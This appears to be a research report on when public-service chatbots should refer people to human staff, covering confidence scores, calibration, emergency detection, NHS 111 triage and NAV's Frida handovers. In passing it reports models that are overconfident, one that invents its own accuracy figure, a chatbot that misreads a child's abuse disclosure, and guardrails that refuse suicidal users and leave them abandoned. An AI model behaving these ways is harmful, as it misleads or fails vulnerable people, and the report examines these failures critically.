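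A scoring rule can be used to choose a point on the curve. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a right answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong one loses τ, and no answer scores zero, where τ is between 0 and 1 and is set higher when errors are worse. The total is positive only if the share of right answers among those given exceeds τ. At τ = 0.9, a system that is right on 85% of the questions it answers scores worse than one that never answers. However, the rule doesn't penalize unanswered questions, even though a person whom a chatbot turns away still has a problem and now has to wait as well.

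Developers can instead train a model to decline by itself, which gives one fixed combination of coverage and risk. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares the two approaches at the same coverage, because a model could otherwise look more accurate simply by answering fewer questions. An adjustable threshold is practical for a public service because a manager can raise it in the week before the tax return deadline and lower it afterwards without retraining the model.

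Selective prediction doesn't by itself guarantee an error rate on new questions. The curve shows only what happened on the test set.

### Learning to defer

A chatbot that refers every question it is unsure about does not take q into account. A method called learning to defer does. Developers collect questions for which they have the right answer, the model's answer and a human's answer, then train a router to predict whether the model or the human is more likely to be right. In terms of the cost rule, the router learns for which questions p exceeds q by enough to justify the cost of referral. For example, it can learn not to refer an obscure question about trusts that advisers also tend to get wrong.

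DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju cite Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) as the main works on the method. Mozannar and Sontag's version is guaranteed to be consistent, which means that with unlimited training data and a flexible enough model, the trained system approaches the best possible division of work. A real service has limited data, so consistency doesn't guarantee it any particular error rate.

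Collecting the data also takes a lot of work, because advisers would have to answer a sample of questions that the chatbot would normally handle, and someone would have to judge both sets of answers. The router is trained on the answers of a particular group of staff, so it becomes out of date when experienced advisers leave.

### Conformal methods

Conformal methods derive the threshold from a limit on errors. Developers set aside a calibration set, a batch of questions not used to build the system, and find the threshold that refers the fewest questions to staff while keeping errors on that set below the limit by a small safety margin.

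Suppose the chatbot may give wrong answers to no more than 5% of all questions, and the calibration set has 500 questions. In the standard version, the number of wrong answers plus one must be at most 5% of 501, which is 25.05, so the developers can accept a threshold that lets through at most 24 wrong answers. The chance that the next question gets a wrong answer is then at most 5%, averaged over possible calibration sets. This holds for any model, even one with poor confidence scores, but with poor scores the chatbot has to refer more people to stay within the limit.

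The guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same mix as the calibration questions. A Budget that changes an income threshold breaks that condition immediately. The 5% limit also applies to the average across topics, so the chatbot could get every question wrong on a topic that makes up 4% of traffic and still meet it. Group-conditional methods set a separate limit for each group, which fits the finding that different topics need different thresholds, but they need enough examples in every group.

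For referral, the labels on the calibration cases matter even more than the mathematics. The guarantee limits missed referrals only if someone has marked which of those cases needed staff. If reviewers mark an answer to an executor as correct because it states the £35,000 rule correctly, the guarantee covers that answer even if the executor needed staff.

### Where the estimate of error comes from

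All these methods need a score for each answer, which must rise or fall with the chance of error. The score can come from word probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, the model's own rating or a separate checker.

Word probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain, but companies that sell access to their models often withhold them. The probabilities also depend on phrasing. A model may split probability between "repay" and "pay back" even when almost all its likely answers state the same rule.

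*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement across 20 replies to each question from GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. It grouped free-text replies by meaning, so different wording did not count as disagreement. Measuring agreement takes a lot of computation, and a model that has learned an out-of-date rule may repeat it in all 20 replies.

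Developers can ask any model to rate its certainty as a percentage, but the rating may partly depend on how they word the request.

Finally, a separate checker can assess the finished answer, using either a second call to the same model or a small program trained to predict errors. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared a second call with the average word probability on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. When Qwen-7B, a small open model, answered only the 80% of questions with the highest scores, its error rate was 36.9% using word probability and 27.1% using the second call. A service that could tolerate errors in 10% of its answers could answer 0.9% of the questions using word probability and 46.3% using the second call. On a test of common misconceptions, the second call again beat average word probability, but a different way of combining the probabilities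 beat both. Developers therefore need to test the scores on their own questions before choosing one.

### Calibration and ranking

The cost rule compares the value of p itself with a threshold, so the estimates must be well calibrated. Two common measures of calibration are expected calibration error and the Brier score. Expected calibration error groups answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.81 for a wrong answer and 0.01 for a right one.

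For a referral threshold to work, a chatbot's confidence scores must be well calibrated and must also rank wrong answers below right ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can score perfectly on calibration error by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time and attaches "90%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold would refer either everyone or no one. The usual measure of ranking, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores would get about 0.5.

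Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found the opposite fault, overconfidence. They asked a model to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open problems in mathematics. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%. The AUROC was 0.714, so the problems it did resolve tended to have higher estimates. That AUROC is based on only about nine successes, and research mathematics is very different from questions about heating payments. Still, the results show why a threshold should be based on the observed error rate at each confidence level and not on the model's own percentage.

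Adjusting the percentages in this way is called recalibration. Xu and colleagues used part of their data to fit a curve that maps GPT-5-mini's stated confidence to its accuracy, then tested it on the rest. The calibration error fell from 0.182 to 0.048. When they measured confidence by agreement between replies instead, the error fell from 0.182 to 0.065, though on multiple-choice questions only. They averaged the stated confidence over many replies too, so the result doesn't show that asking once is enough.

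For services covering many topics, recalibration may improve a chatbot's overall calibration without correcting it on each topic. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that recalibration reduced the calibration error across all their test sets combined, but the error within each set stayed at 0.14 to 0.18. A government chatbot could look well calibrated overall while being overconfident on tax and underconfident on driving licences.

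Models also differ widely. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for a confidence percentage with every answer. Someone who guessed at random and always said 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Within each generation, the larger model had the better score, so public bodies that choose small models to save money may get less reliable confidence ratings.

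A quarter of the questions had answers the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models tended to give 25% on these, so they could recognise when they had no way of knowing a fact. But those questions asked for the unknown fact directly, unlike the one about the heating payment.

A chatbot that searches official guidance can also retrieve irrelevant pages. *URAG* (2026) tested the effect of such pages by adding ten irrelevant documents to the ten that the search had found. On two of three tasks, most systems became less accurate and less certain. Because certainty also fell, a referral threshold could catch some of the extra errors.

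Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six companies' flagship models financial questions, first with only the relevant documents and then with those documents among many others. Accuracy fell for all six, from 85.2% to 67.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a separate chart-reading quiz, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence averaged 97.8 out of 100 and it was right 84.3% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 89.3 and was right 97.1% of the time. Sánchez works for an AI company and acknowledges that some of his conclusions depend on how the answers were graded. But if the quiz figures are roughly right, a department that changes supplier and keeps its old referral threshold could refer the wrong people.

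### When models choose to escalate

Some designs use no score and let the model decide whether to refer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make that choice. Each model predicted a human decision, such as whether a lender would approve a loan or whether readers would find a comment toxic, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a human. The researchers told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, and worked out the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

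The models' implicit thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%. A model with a threshold over 100% would escalate more than half the time even if it were always right. Thresholds also varied within model families. GPT-5-mini's was 53% and the smaller GPT-5-nano's was 91%, so replacing one with the other could overwhelm a helpline or leave it idle. Model size did not predict whether the threshold would rise or fall.

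Without the accuracy figure, the models had to estimate their own accuracy, and they were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in particular conditions it was anywhere from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

Instructions improved the models' choices, but unevenly. The researchers told the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% accuracy the right threshold for acting. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, this raised the share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Letting it reason at length without this information made no difference, but combining the two raised the share to 78.8%. With both, GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1%.

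Training the Qwen model on worked examples of the cost calculation taught it to apply the rule but not to estimate p. With the accuracy figure provided, its choices were almost perfect, even on a type of task it had not trained on. When the researchers removed the figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. At the four-to-one cost ratio, it then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

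The percentages come from yes-or-no predictions in a setup where the human counted as always right, so they will not apply to a benefits chatbot. The results still suggest that a public service should keep the cost calculation in ordinary software, where officials can inspect it, and base it on error rates measured on the service's own questions.

### What people add when the model is least sure

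Referring the chatbot's least confident cases to people makes sense only if they do better on those cases than it does. Xu and colleagues tested this with more than 420 people recruited online and 1,886 questions on general knowledge, long documents, science and detecting deception. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they compared the model with people working alone and with people who could see the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each.

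On the 122 test questions in that group, the model was right 37.7% of the time, people working alone 28.4%, and people with the model's suggestions 38.3%. In the cost rule, the error rate is about 0.72 for unaided people (q) and 0.62 for the model (p), so referring questions to unaided people makes things worse no matter how much an error costs. People with suggestions beat the model by 0.6 points. Even if that difference is real, a £6 referral would be worth paying for only if an error cost more than £1,000. The suggestions helped mainly where the model was right. Where it was wrong, people's accuracy rose by 5.3 points with suggestions, which was not statistically significant.

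Routing questions between the model and people based on the model's confidence raised accuracy across the full test set from 68.9% to 69.3% at best. There was little to gain because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the confidence scores for right and wrong answers were too similar to identify those questions reliably. The study was far too small to establish a gain of 0.4 percentage points.

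In Shi and colleagues' follow-up, routing had more room to improve accuracy. They chose 3,957 questions on which people and models were about equally accurate, and used the most common answer from three people as the human answer. People were right and Claude Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a perfect router would have raised accuracy from Claude's 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of test set, confidence score and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination with hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below using only the people or only the model, whichever was better overall. Routers trained on both human and model results, an approach similar to learning to defer, gave inconsistent gains.

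Both studies used members of the public, and many of the questions would be too hard for most people. But a tax adviser answering an executor knows the field, may be able to see the person's records, and can ask for missing details, so her q is probably much lower than 0.72. That is a reason for optimism about referral in public services, but neither study measured q for trained staff. A department could do so by giving its advisers a sample of the chatbot's least confident cases and marking both the advisers' answers and the chatbot's.

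A staff member's error rate may also depend on when the case reaches her. In a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) found that workers were much less effective when they took over after software had detected a frustrated customer. When they stepped in on their own initiative before that point, they could resolve the problem and partly restore the customer's mood. A high threshold can therefore make a referral less effective if it keeps people with the chatbot until they lose patience.

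## Referral of urgent and dangerous cases

Threats to life, abuse, medical emergencies and immediate homelessness need their own referral trigger, based on signs of danger in the message regardless of how confident the chatbot is in its answer. The general referral rule depends on the chance of a wrong answer, so it can't identify cases where a correct answer leaves someone in danger. For example, a man asks a benefits chatbot, "My landlord wants me out by six tonight, can I get help with my rent?" The chatbot may find the right page, state the benefit rules correctly and be justifiably confident, but the man still has nowhere to sleep.

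The check for danger has to run before the other checks. In a tax chatbot, a router that checks the subject first could decline a message about a violent partner as off-topic. According to DSIT's October 2025 description, the first check in GOV.UK Chat rejects any message in which it finds a telephone number. If someone wrote "please ring me" and gave her number, she would get a notice about personal data, and a later danger check would never receive her message.

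### Recognising danger in a message

The maternal health assistant in *MATRI* (2026) has one layer for messages that state a danger outright and another for messages that only hint at it. Fixed rules catch explicit statements of, for example, severe bleeding, loss of consciousness or domestic violence. If no rule applies, the second layer compares the meaning of the message with known descriptions of symptoms, to catch colloquial or vague wording. A benefits chatbot could use the same design. A rule would catch "he hit me", but only the second layer could catch "I can't go home while he's there".

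The same words can also be urgent for one person and not for another. *MATRI* treats a severe headache as a crisis during pregnancy and as a same-day problem after the birth. The Indian system in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) therefore reads each message together with the patient's care programme and profile, which may include her due date or her baby's age. Similarly, the urgency of "I have to leave my flat" depends on whether the person must leave tonight or in two months, and a chatbot without access to records has to ask which it is.

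A chatbot that can't ask for more detail has to risk either missing an emergency or raising a false alarm. *Script Gap* (2025), a test on messages in Indian languages, instructs the model to label messages as emergency, non-emergency or insufficient information, and to choose emergency when in doubt between that and insufficient information. This rule catches more people in danger but also raises more false alarms.

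### Rare emergencies and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when emergencies are rare. In an invented example, 50 of 100,000 messages are emergencies. A detector with 96% sensitivity catches 48 and misses 2. If its specificity is 99%, it raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 99,950 messages, or about 1,000. Staff receive roughly 1,048 alarms, of which about one in 22 is real.

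Overall accuracy is a useless measure here because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.95% of the messages correctly, compared with 99.0% for this detector.

If staff need five minutes to read each conversation and decide what to do, handling the alarms takes 87 hours. Staff will typically see about twenty false alarms for each real one, and they must not start dismissing alarms out of habit. They also need to know how to respond to a real one, which a tax adviser may never have learned.

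Staff also need to be available for urgent cases at night. A telephone service for mothers in Bangladesh received 64.7% of its urgent and semi-urgent calls between 8 pm and 8 am, according to *Patients' and Doctors' Perceptions of a Mobile Phone–Based Consultation Service*. GOV.UK One Login's live agents would be off duty throughout those hours.

It is probably better to make false alarms less disruptive than to cut staff workload by making the detector stricter. Raising specificity to 99.9% would leave only about 100 false alarms, but if sensitivity fell to 80% as a result, the detector would miss 10 emergencies instead of 2. The chatbot could instead show an emergency number beside its normal answer and ask whether the person is safe, while staff check the conversation. The wording needs care, because a false alarm can upset the person. The scoring scheme in *Between Help and Harm* (2025),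 an evaluation of how language models handle mental health crises, penalises replies that wrongly assume a crisis and frighten the user.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on who uses the service. Doctors at the Bangladeshi service rated 1.23% of the 5,288 calls with complete data as urgent. The table applies the same invented detector to 100,000 messages at each rate.

| | 50 emergencies | 1,230 emergencies |
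|---|---|---|
| Caught | 48 | 1,181 |
| Missed | 2 | 49 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 988 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 5% | 54% |

A department could buy a detector because most of its alarms on a maternal helpline were real, then find that almost all of its alarms on a tax service are false.

Misses are also hard to measure when emergencies are rare. In the first column, almost 99,000 messages raised no alarm, and two of them are emergencies. A random sample of 1,000 of these messages has about a 2% chance of including either one. Developers therefore need a test set with many known emergencies. Fifty is too few, because a detector that catches 48 of them could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 86% to over 99%.

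### NHS 111 by telephone

Health services offer the closest real evidence, because researchers can compare the services' decisions with hospital records. Triage means sorting people by urgency. Under-triage is treating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage is treating it as more urgent.

NHS 111 is England's service for urgent health problems. Its telephone call handlers have no medical training and follow a software script. A clinician, usually a nurse, then reassesses about half of callers. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) linked 98,946 calls that went through both stages between April 2019 and October 2020 to hospital records for the next 24 hours. The table compares the two stages by whether callers went to an emergency department.

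| | Call handlers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, where "urgent" means care within 6 hours | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Specificity, where "urgent" means care within 1 hour | 65.4% | 97.7% |
| Share of callers rated as needing care within 2 hours who attended | 20.8% | 46.0% |

Call handlers often overestimate urgency but miss few serious cases, while clinicians overestimate it less often and miss more. Hospitals admitted 7,931 of the callers, and clinicians had rated 1,477 of them as able to wait longer than six hours. That is 18.6% of the people admitted, but only 1.5% of all calls. A service could truthfully publish either figure as its under-triage rate, but only the first measures how likely it is to miss a seriously ill caller.

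Hospital visits are an imperfect test of triage. Callers heard the clinician's advice last, and some went to hospital because of it, so the clinicians' ratings look more predictive than they were. Also, 63.4% of the admitted patients whom clinicians had potentially under-triaged went home within a day.

The odds of a clinician giving a non-urgent rating to a patient who was then admitted differed sixteenfold across the middle 95% of clinicians. The odds were also higher for calls between midnight and 6 am and for calls under five minutes. A public body that has staff check its chatbot's alarms should expect them to miss some emergencies too, especially when they are tired or rushed.

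*Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* followed 40,261 patients triaged by phone during the first wave of the pandemic, of whom 3% died or needed organ support within 30 days. Because these outcomes were rare, they occurred in only one in 18 of the 15,925 people for whom NHS 111 arranged an ambulance or urgent assessment. NHS 111 gave less urgent advice to 310 of the 1,200 people who went on to die or need organ support, although some may have become seriously ill only after the call.

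### NHS 111 online

The online version replaces the call handler with a questionnaire. After taking a postcode, it asks users to confirm that they have none of six symptoms that could indicate a life-threatening condition. If they can't, it tells them to call 999, the emergency number, and ends. In the telephone service, a call handler asks about the same symptoms and, if the caller can't rule them all out, transfers the call for an ambulance response.

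In *Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 telephone service*, Turner, Knowles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,728 online users and 795 telephone users about what they did after using the service. Of the online users, 67.5% said they had followed the advice in full, compared with 88% of telephone users. Over the next seven days, 31% of online users contacted no health service, compared with 16% of telephone users.

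The missing human voice may not explain the whole difference. Nobody assigned people to one service or the other, online users were younger, and the telephone users came from only two areas. The survey also covered every kind of advice, so it doesn't show how many people ignored an instruction to call 999. But few online users had reason to do nothing. In earlier data on 470,008 online contacts, the service advised only 0.3% to manage their symptoms themselves and directed 12.4% to an emergency ambulance. Some of the 31% probably didn't use a referral the service had recommended.

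NHS 111 Online often gives urgent advice. In April 2024, 10% of its 661,987 completed sessions ended with an ambulance outcome and 8% with self-care advice, according to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*. These figures don't show how often the service over-triages or under-triages people, because they include only the software's recommendations and not what was wrong with each person.

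People sometimes ignore advice for good reason. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) analysed 3.6 million telephone calls in Yorkshire and the Humber and found that 11% of callers advised to care for themselves or see a GP went to an emergency department anyway. Sexton and colleagues, citing work by Lewis and others, report that hospital staff assessed 88% of such patients as having urgent needs. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone who needs urgent care, that person has to ignore its advice to get it.

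### Maternal helpdesks in Kenya and South Africa

Text message services for mothers are more like chatbots, because users describe problems in their own words. In Kenya, the non-profit Jacaranda Health runs PROMPTS, which sends advice to pregnant women and new mothers and answers their questions. *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the triage model that Jacaranda adopted in June 2022.

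The model estimates the probability that a message expresses each of 58 intents, such as bleeding or a clinic visit. Experts have separately given each intent a risk score, and the system weights these scores by the probabilities. In an invented example, a message has a 70% chance of being about tiredness, with a risk of 1, and a 30% chance of being about heavy bleeding, with a risk of 10. Its weighted risk is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7, so it moves up the queue even though it is more likely to be about tiredness. The method works less well for unlikely dangers, because a 3% chance of bleeding would raise the score only to 1.27.

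In a two-week field test with 5,323 messages, the system's confidence in an intent determined who replied. Above 75%, the system sent a prepared reply and asked whether it had answered the question. "Yes" closed the case, and any other response, or silence, alerted the helpdesk. Zhang and colleagues describe no exception for dangerous intents, so a woman who was bleeding could apparently close her own case by saying the reply had answered her question. The reply may well have told her to go to hospital, but her "yes" would not confirm that she went.

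On messages that staff had already labelled, precision for bleeding was 78.3%, up from 59.6% with the previous model. About one in five messages that the new model labelled as bleeding was therefore about something else. Precision does not measure under-triage, in which the model puts a woman with bleeding in another category and she could die as a result.

In *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether PROMPTS as a whole changed what women did. They randomly assigned 40 health facilities to offer the service or not and followed 6,139 women recruited in late 2021. The helpdesk answered about 86% of messages automatically and passed the rest to staff. Vatsa and colleagues cite a one-minute response time for high-priority cases, but they did not measure it in the trial.

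Women whom the facilities had invited to join knew more about danger signs in pregnancy, but the trial found no significant effect on its combined measure of whether women sought care for those signs. Among the separate measures, care for the mother's own danger signs after birth rose by 2.1 percentage points. The answers were self-reported, and most of the fieldwork took place before the new triage model arrived. Because the trial compared everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, it can't show how many women followed an urgent referral from the helpdesk.

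PROMPTS has gone beyond signposting in one county, Kakamega. In *Proceedings of the 2023 International Maternal Newborn Health Conference* (2024), Waita and Bwire of Jacaranda Health report linking it to an ambulance dispatch service there, which they say connected 1,371 women to care in ten months and cut response times by 90%. These are the operator's own figures, and they don't measure how many other women needed an ambulance and did not get one.

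MomConnect, South Africa's government service, also has a helpdesk for mothers. IDinsight's *Using AI to improve maternal health chatbots in South Africa* describes an early version of its urgency detection, which looked for keywords. In *Enhancing Maternal Healthcare*, Zhao and Samey later trained a small language model to compare each message with a list of danger signs and return the best match, a probability and a reason. To protect privacy, they trained it on about 12,000 artificial messages that another model had written after an analysis of about 4,000 real ones.

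In a test on 3,000 messages, the model did better than GPT-3.5-Turbo and worse than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The main measures were overall accuracy, which is not very informative when most messages are not urgent, and AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks urgent messages above others. Neither gives the share of urgent messages that the helpdesk would miss. Several of the model's mistakes involved ambiguous messages that a human operator can resolve immediately. The training data contained few such messages because the checking step had favoured clear cases.

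Language makes urgent cases harder to detect. In *Detecting Urgency in Multilingual Medical SMS in Kenya*, even the best models fell short of the minimum standard of clinical usefulness that the researchers had set in advance.

### Giving a number and making a connection

Recent tests of language models concentrate on suicide and mental health crises. A chatbot that recognises a crisis can direct the person to a helpline or bring someone else into the conversation. Someone in distress may be unable to contact a helpline alone. Helplines also lose callers. *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* reports that nearly 18% of calls to NHS 111 in 2022 ended before the caller spoke to a health adviser.

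Many models fail even at signposting. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) scored 25 leading models against criteria that clinicians wrote for each scenario. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, the median model 71.4%, and clinicians' replies 98.7%. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one recommended step for directing the person to help. That figure counts a reply that left out one of several contacts the same as one that gave none. Still, a public service can't assume that a model will make the referral just because it has recognised the danger.

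*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025) tested seven chatbots with a scenario involving suicidal thoughts, and only three gave a specific telephone number. Two of those gave it only two messages after the user disclosed the thoughts, and neither made the number a tappable link. Newer models may do better, but a service can avoid the problem by having ordinary software show a fixed message with the number as soon as the trigger fires. *MATRI* uses prepared templates for its escalations.

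Refusing to continue is also risky. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) warn that if a chatbot withdraws when someone mentions suicide, it may discourage them from seeking further help or leave them feeling abandoned. A guardrail that blocks a suicidal message and displays a standard refusal would be withdrawing in this way, even though a safety test might count the block as a success.

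Chatbots can fail to recognise abuse. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* describes a test in which someone posing as a child told a mental health chatbot about being raped. The chatbot expressed sympathy, then called the child's care for connection "really kind of beautiful".

These tests score the text of the reply, so a model could get full marks for giving the right phone number at the right moment even if nobody answered the call.

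### Tax and benefits chatbots

Triage results from health services apply only partly to other public services. People come to NHS 111 with symptoms, so the service can ask every user about six specific symptoms before it assesses their problem. A tax authority could hardly ask everyone with a question about a tax code whether they are thinking of suicide, so its chatbot has to rely on what people volunteer. Emergencies are probably also much rarer there, so there would be more false alarms for each real emergency.

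Medicine has agreed danger signs, and the MomConnect model works from a list of them. A benefits service would have to write its own list, with dangers such as eviction that night, an empty electricity meter or a partner who controls the money, and test it on the words its own users write. A benefits adviser can fix a missing payment but can't find someone a bed, so the chatbot may also have to connect people to a council's housing team or a domestic abuse service that is open at that hour.

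Missed emergencies are also harder to detect with a public service chatbot than in emergency patient triage, which EU law classes as high-risk. Triage leaves hospital records that researchers can link to each call, but a benefits department generally won't know that someone slept in a car after using its chatbot. The published results of the GOV.UK Chat pilots do not include a miss rate for emergencies. The Government Digital Service could measure it by testing the chatbot on several hundred realistic emergency messages, some of them indirect, written by crisis workers and housing advisers. It could then publish the share that the chatbot recognised and the share in which a person took over.

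## Handing a conversation to a member of staff

Even when a chatbot correctly judges that a case needs staff, the person can drop out before getting help. People typically have to get an offer of help, prove who they are, reach the right team, wait for someone to read their history, wait in a queue, and stay for the reply. If nine in ten of those who reached each step completed it, only about 53% would complete all six.

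The main example is Frida, a chatbot that the Norwegian welfare agency NAV launched in 2018 to reduce telephone calls and to pass people on to its contact centre when they needed it. Since then, anyone who wants a live chat with an adviser has had to go through Frida, according to NAV's own evaluation, *Chatboten Frida og utvikling i kanalbruk hos Nav* (The chatbot Frida and trends in channel use at NAV; McVey, 2025).

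### Who has to act next

Signposting leaves the person to find the right team, prove their identity and wait. It looks simpler than a handover only because most of the steps happen outside the chatbot.

*SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into automated checks, includes a strict test of whether a customer service reply has connected someone with a human. A live transfer passes, as does a support ticket for a specialist or a promise that staff will get in touch, because the service then has to act next. Giving a telephone number, an email address or a link to a general support page doesn't count. A ticket isn't a full handover, because the conversation stops, but it makes the service responsible for continuing it. GOV.UK Chat has no handover, so the user has to take the next step.

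With a handover, the service can also log the time of each step and see where people drop out. After signposting, the service cannot tell from the chatbot's log whether the person got through to an adviser or gave up after 40 minutes on hold.

### The offer

During opening hours, Frida's users can ask for an adviser, or Frida can offer one. Verne (2022), in lecture slides from the University of Oslo, gives an example where the offer matters. Someone writes that they are having a child and asks what to apply for. Frida doesn't recognise the request, asks for a short question that names the benefit, and shows a button for more help. The person then asks how to get money while expecting a child, and Frida instead explains how to find payment dates.

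The first reply made the failure obvious. The second was worse because Frida had matched the question to the wrong prepared answer, which the software would not register as a failure. Frida also asked for the name of a benefit, which the person was trying to find out.

Other people want an adviser from the start but still meet the chatbot Frida first, according to Steinstø (2020), *Bruk av chatbot i praksis* (Using a chatbot in practice), a master's thesis on NAV. They have good reason to try to get past it, but a service can make that hard, as the simulated bank in *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test for AI agents, does. If a customer asks for a person about something the agent can handle, the agent has to try to help first, and unless a more specific rule applies, it may transfer the customer only after the fourth request. If a fifth of customers left after each of the first three requests, about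 half would remain to make the fourth. A public service with that rule would choose who reaches staff by their persistence, which has little to do with how badly they need staff.

### Identity and the right team

An adviser can explain a rule to anyone, but has to know who is asking before discussing that person's payments. People who phone NAV can ask general questions anonymously, but must give their national identity number to discuss their own case. McVey reports that in the live chat, people who log in can get guidance on their case and anonymous users get general answers. The English version of NAV's *Contact us*, updated in April 2024, mentions only anonymous chat, where staff can't see any personal information. NAV may have changed the service between the two accounts, or the English page may have been incomplete.

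Someone can wait for an adviser, ask why her benefit is late, and learn that she has to log in or telephone, so the handover becomes signposting. Telling people before the transfer that questions about their case need a login would save some of them the wait, but it wouldn't help anyone who can't log in.

It is just as easy to choose the wrong team. NAV's callers pick a topic on the keypad, and people who use its written service, "Skriv til oss" (Write to us), choose a subject and a benefit so that their message reaches a specialist. This works for people who know what their problem is called. A chatbot could help the others by asking a few questions before the transfer. A NAV adviser pointed out that Frida often has no information on whether someone asking about sickness benefit is an employee or an employer, although the answer may differ between the two and employers have their own telephone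 number.

A chatbot can also hand a conversation to staff who want to help but can't. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* describes a live chat pilot in New York's WIC programme, which provides food and support to mothers and young children. The non-profit and the state's health department added live chat with staff to an existing chatbot, Wanda. Nearly half of Wanda's users thought they were starting an application. Local agencies run the programme, so the state's chat staff had no access to the case systems and often had to refer people to those agencies. The partners decided against a permanent live chat and improved the chatbot and website instead. That was probably sensible, because a direct link to the local agency would have saved people from queuing twice.

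### What the adviser sees

A NAV adviser who takes over a chat also receives its history, and *Developing human/AI interactions for chat-based customer services* (2022) describes how staff use it. NAV funded the study, which two of its employees and two university researchers wrote after workshops with the agency's chat staff. One adviser explained that the user first gets an automatic message asking for a minute while the adviser reads the transcript. The adviser then skims it for what the person asked, what Frida replied and where the misunderstanding arose.

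The person has to wait while the adviser reads. Advisers can have up to three chats open at once, so the person may also have to wait while the adviser answers two others. If nothing appears on her screen for several minutes, she could easily decide that nobody is there.

An adviser told the researchers that a quick summary from Frida would be better than reading the whole log. Commercial products now offer this. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes the conversation history and relevant details to staff, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. Neither appears to check whether the employee has understood the case.

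A summary of the conversation can save staff time but leave out the person's main point. Suppose an executor mentions once that the heating payment was her father's, and the chatbot misses this and explains the income threshold. If the same system writes the summary, it may well describe her query as a question about the threshold. An adviser who reads the transcript might notice the word "father's". It would be safer to give staff the summary with the person's own messages underneath, and to let the person check and correct the summary.

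Some NAV advisers also ask Frida questions during live chats, to find a rule quickly or check that it hasn't changed. One adviser thought that Frida would always have the latest regulations. Asking Frida is useful for an adviser who has forgotten a rate, but it is not an independent check. If Frida's prepared answer is out of date, the adviser may repeat it to a person who came to question that same answer.

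*AI/Human Augmentation* (Vassilakopoulou and Pappas, 2022) points out that researchers have paid more attention to how the public uses chatbots than to how staff take over from them. NAV is unusual in having both the study of its advisers and a thesis on the transfer itself, *Improving handovers between a public service chatbot and chat employees* (Mygland and Schibbye, 2021).

### Waiting, and arriving after closing time

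According to McVey, the average wait at NAV is four minutes for a live chat and seven for a telephone call. Those waits are short, and most people who use either channel say afterwards that they got an answer. McVey finds it surprising that so few use the live chat. This may be because people have to go through Frida to reach it, and some may leave without learning that it exists.

Callers who don't want to hold can sometimes have NAV ring them back. This helps people who are low on phone credit or calling near the end of a lunch break, although they can still miss the return call.

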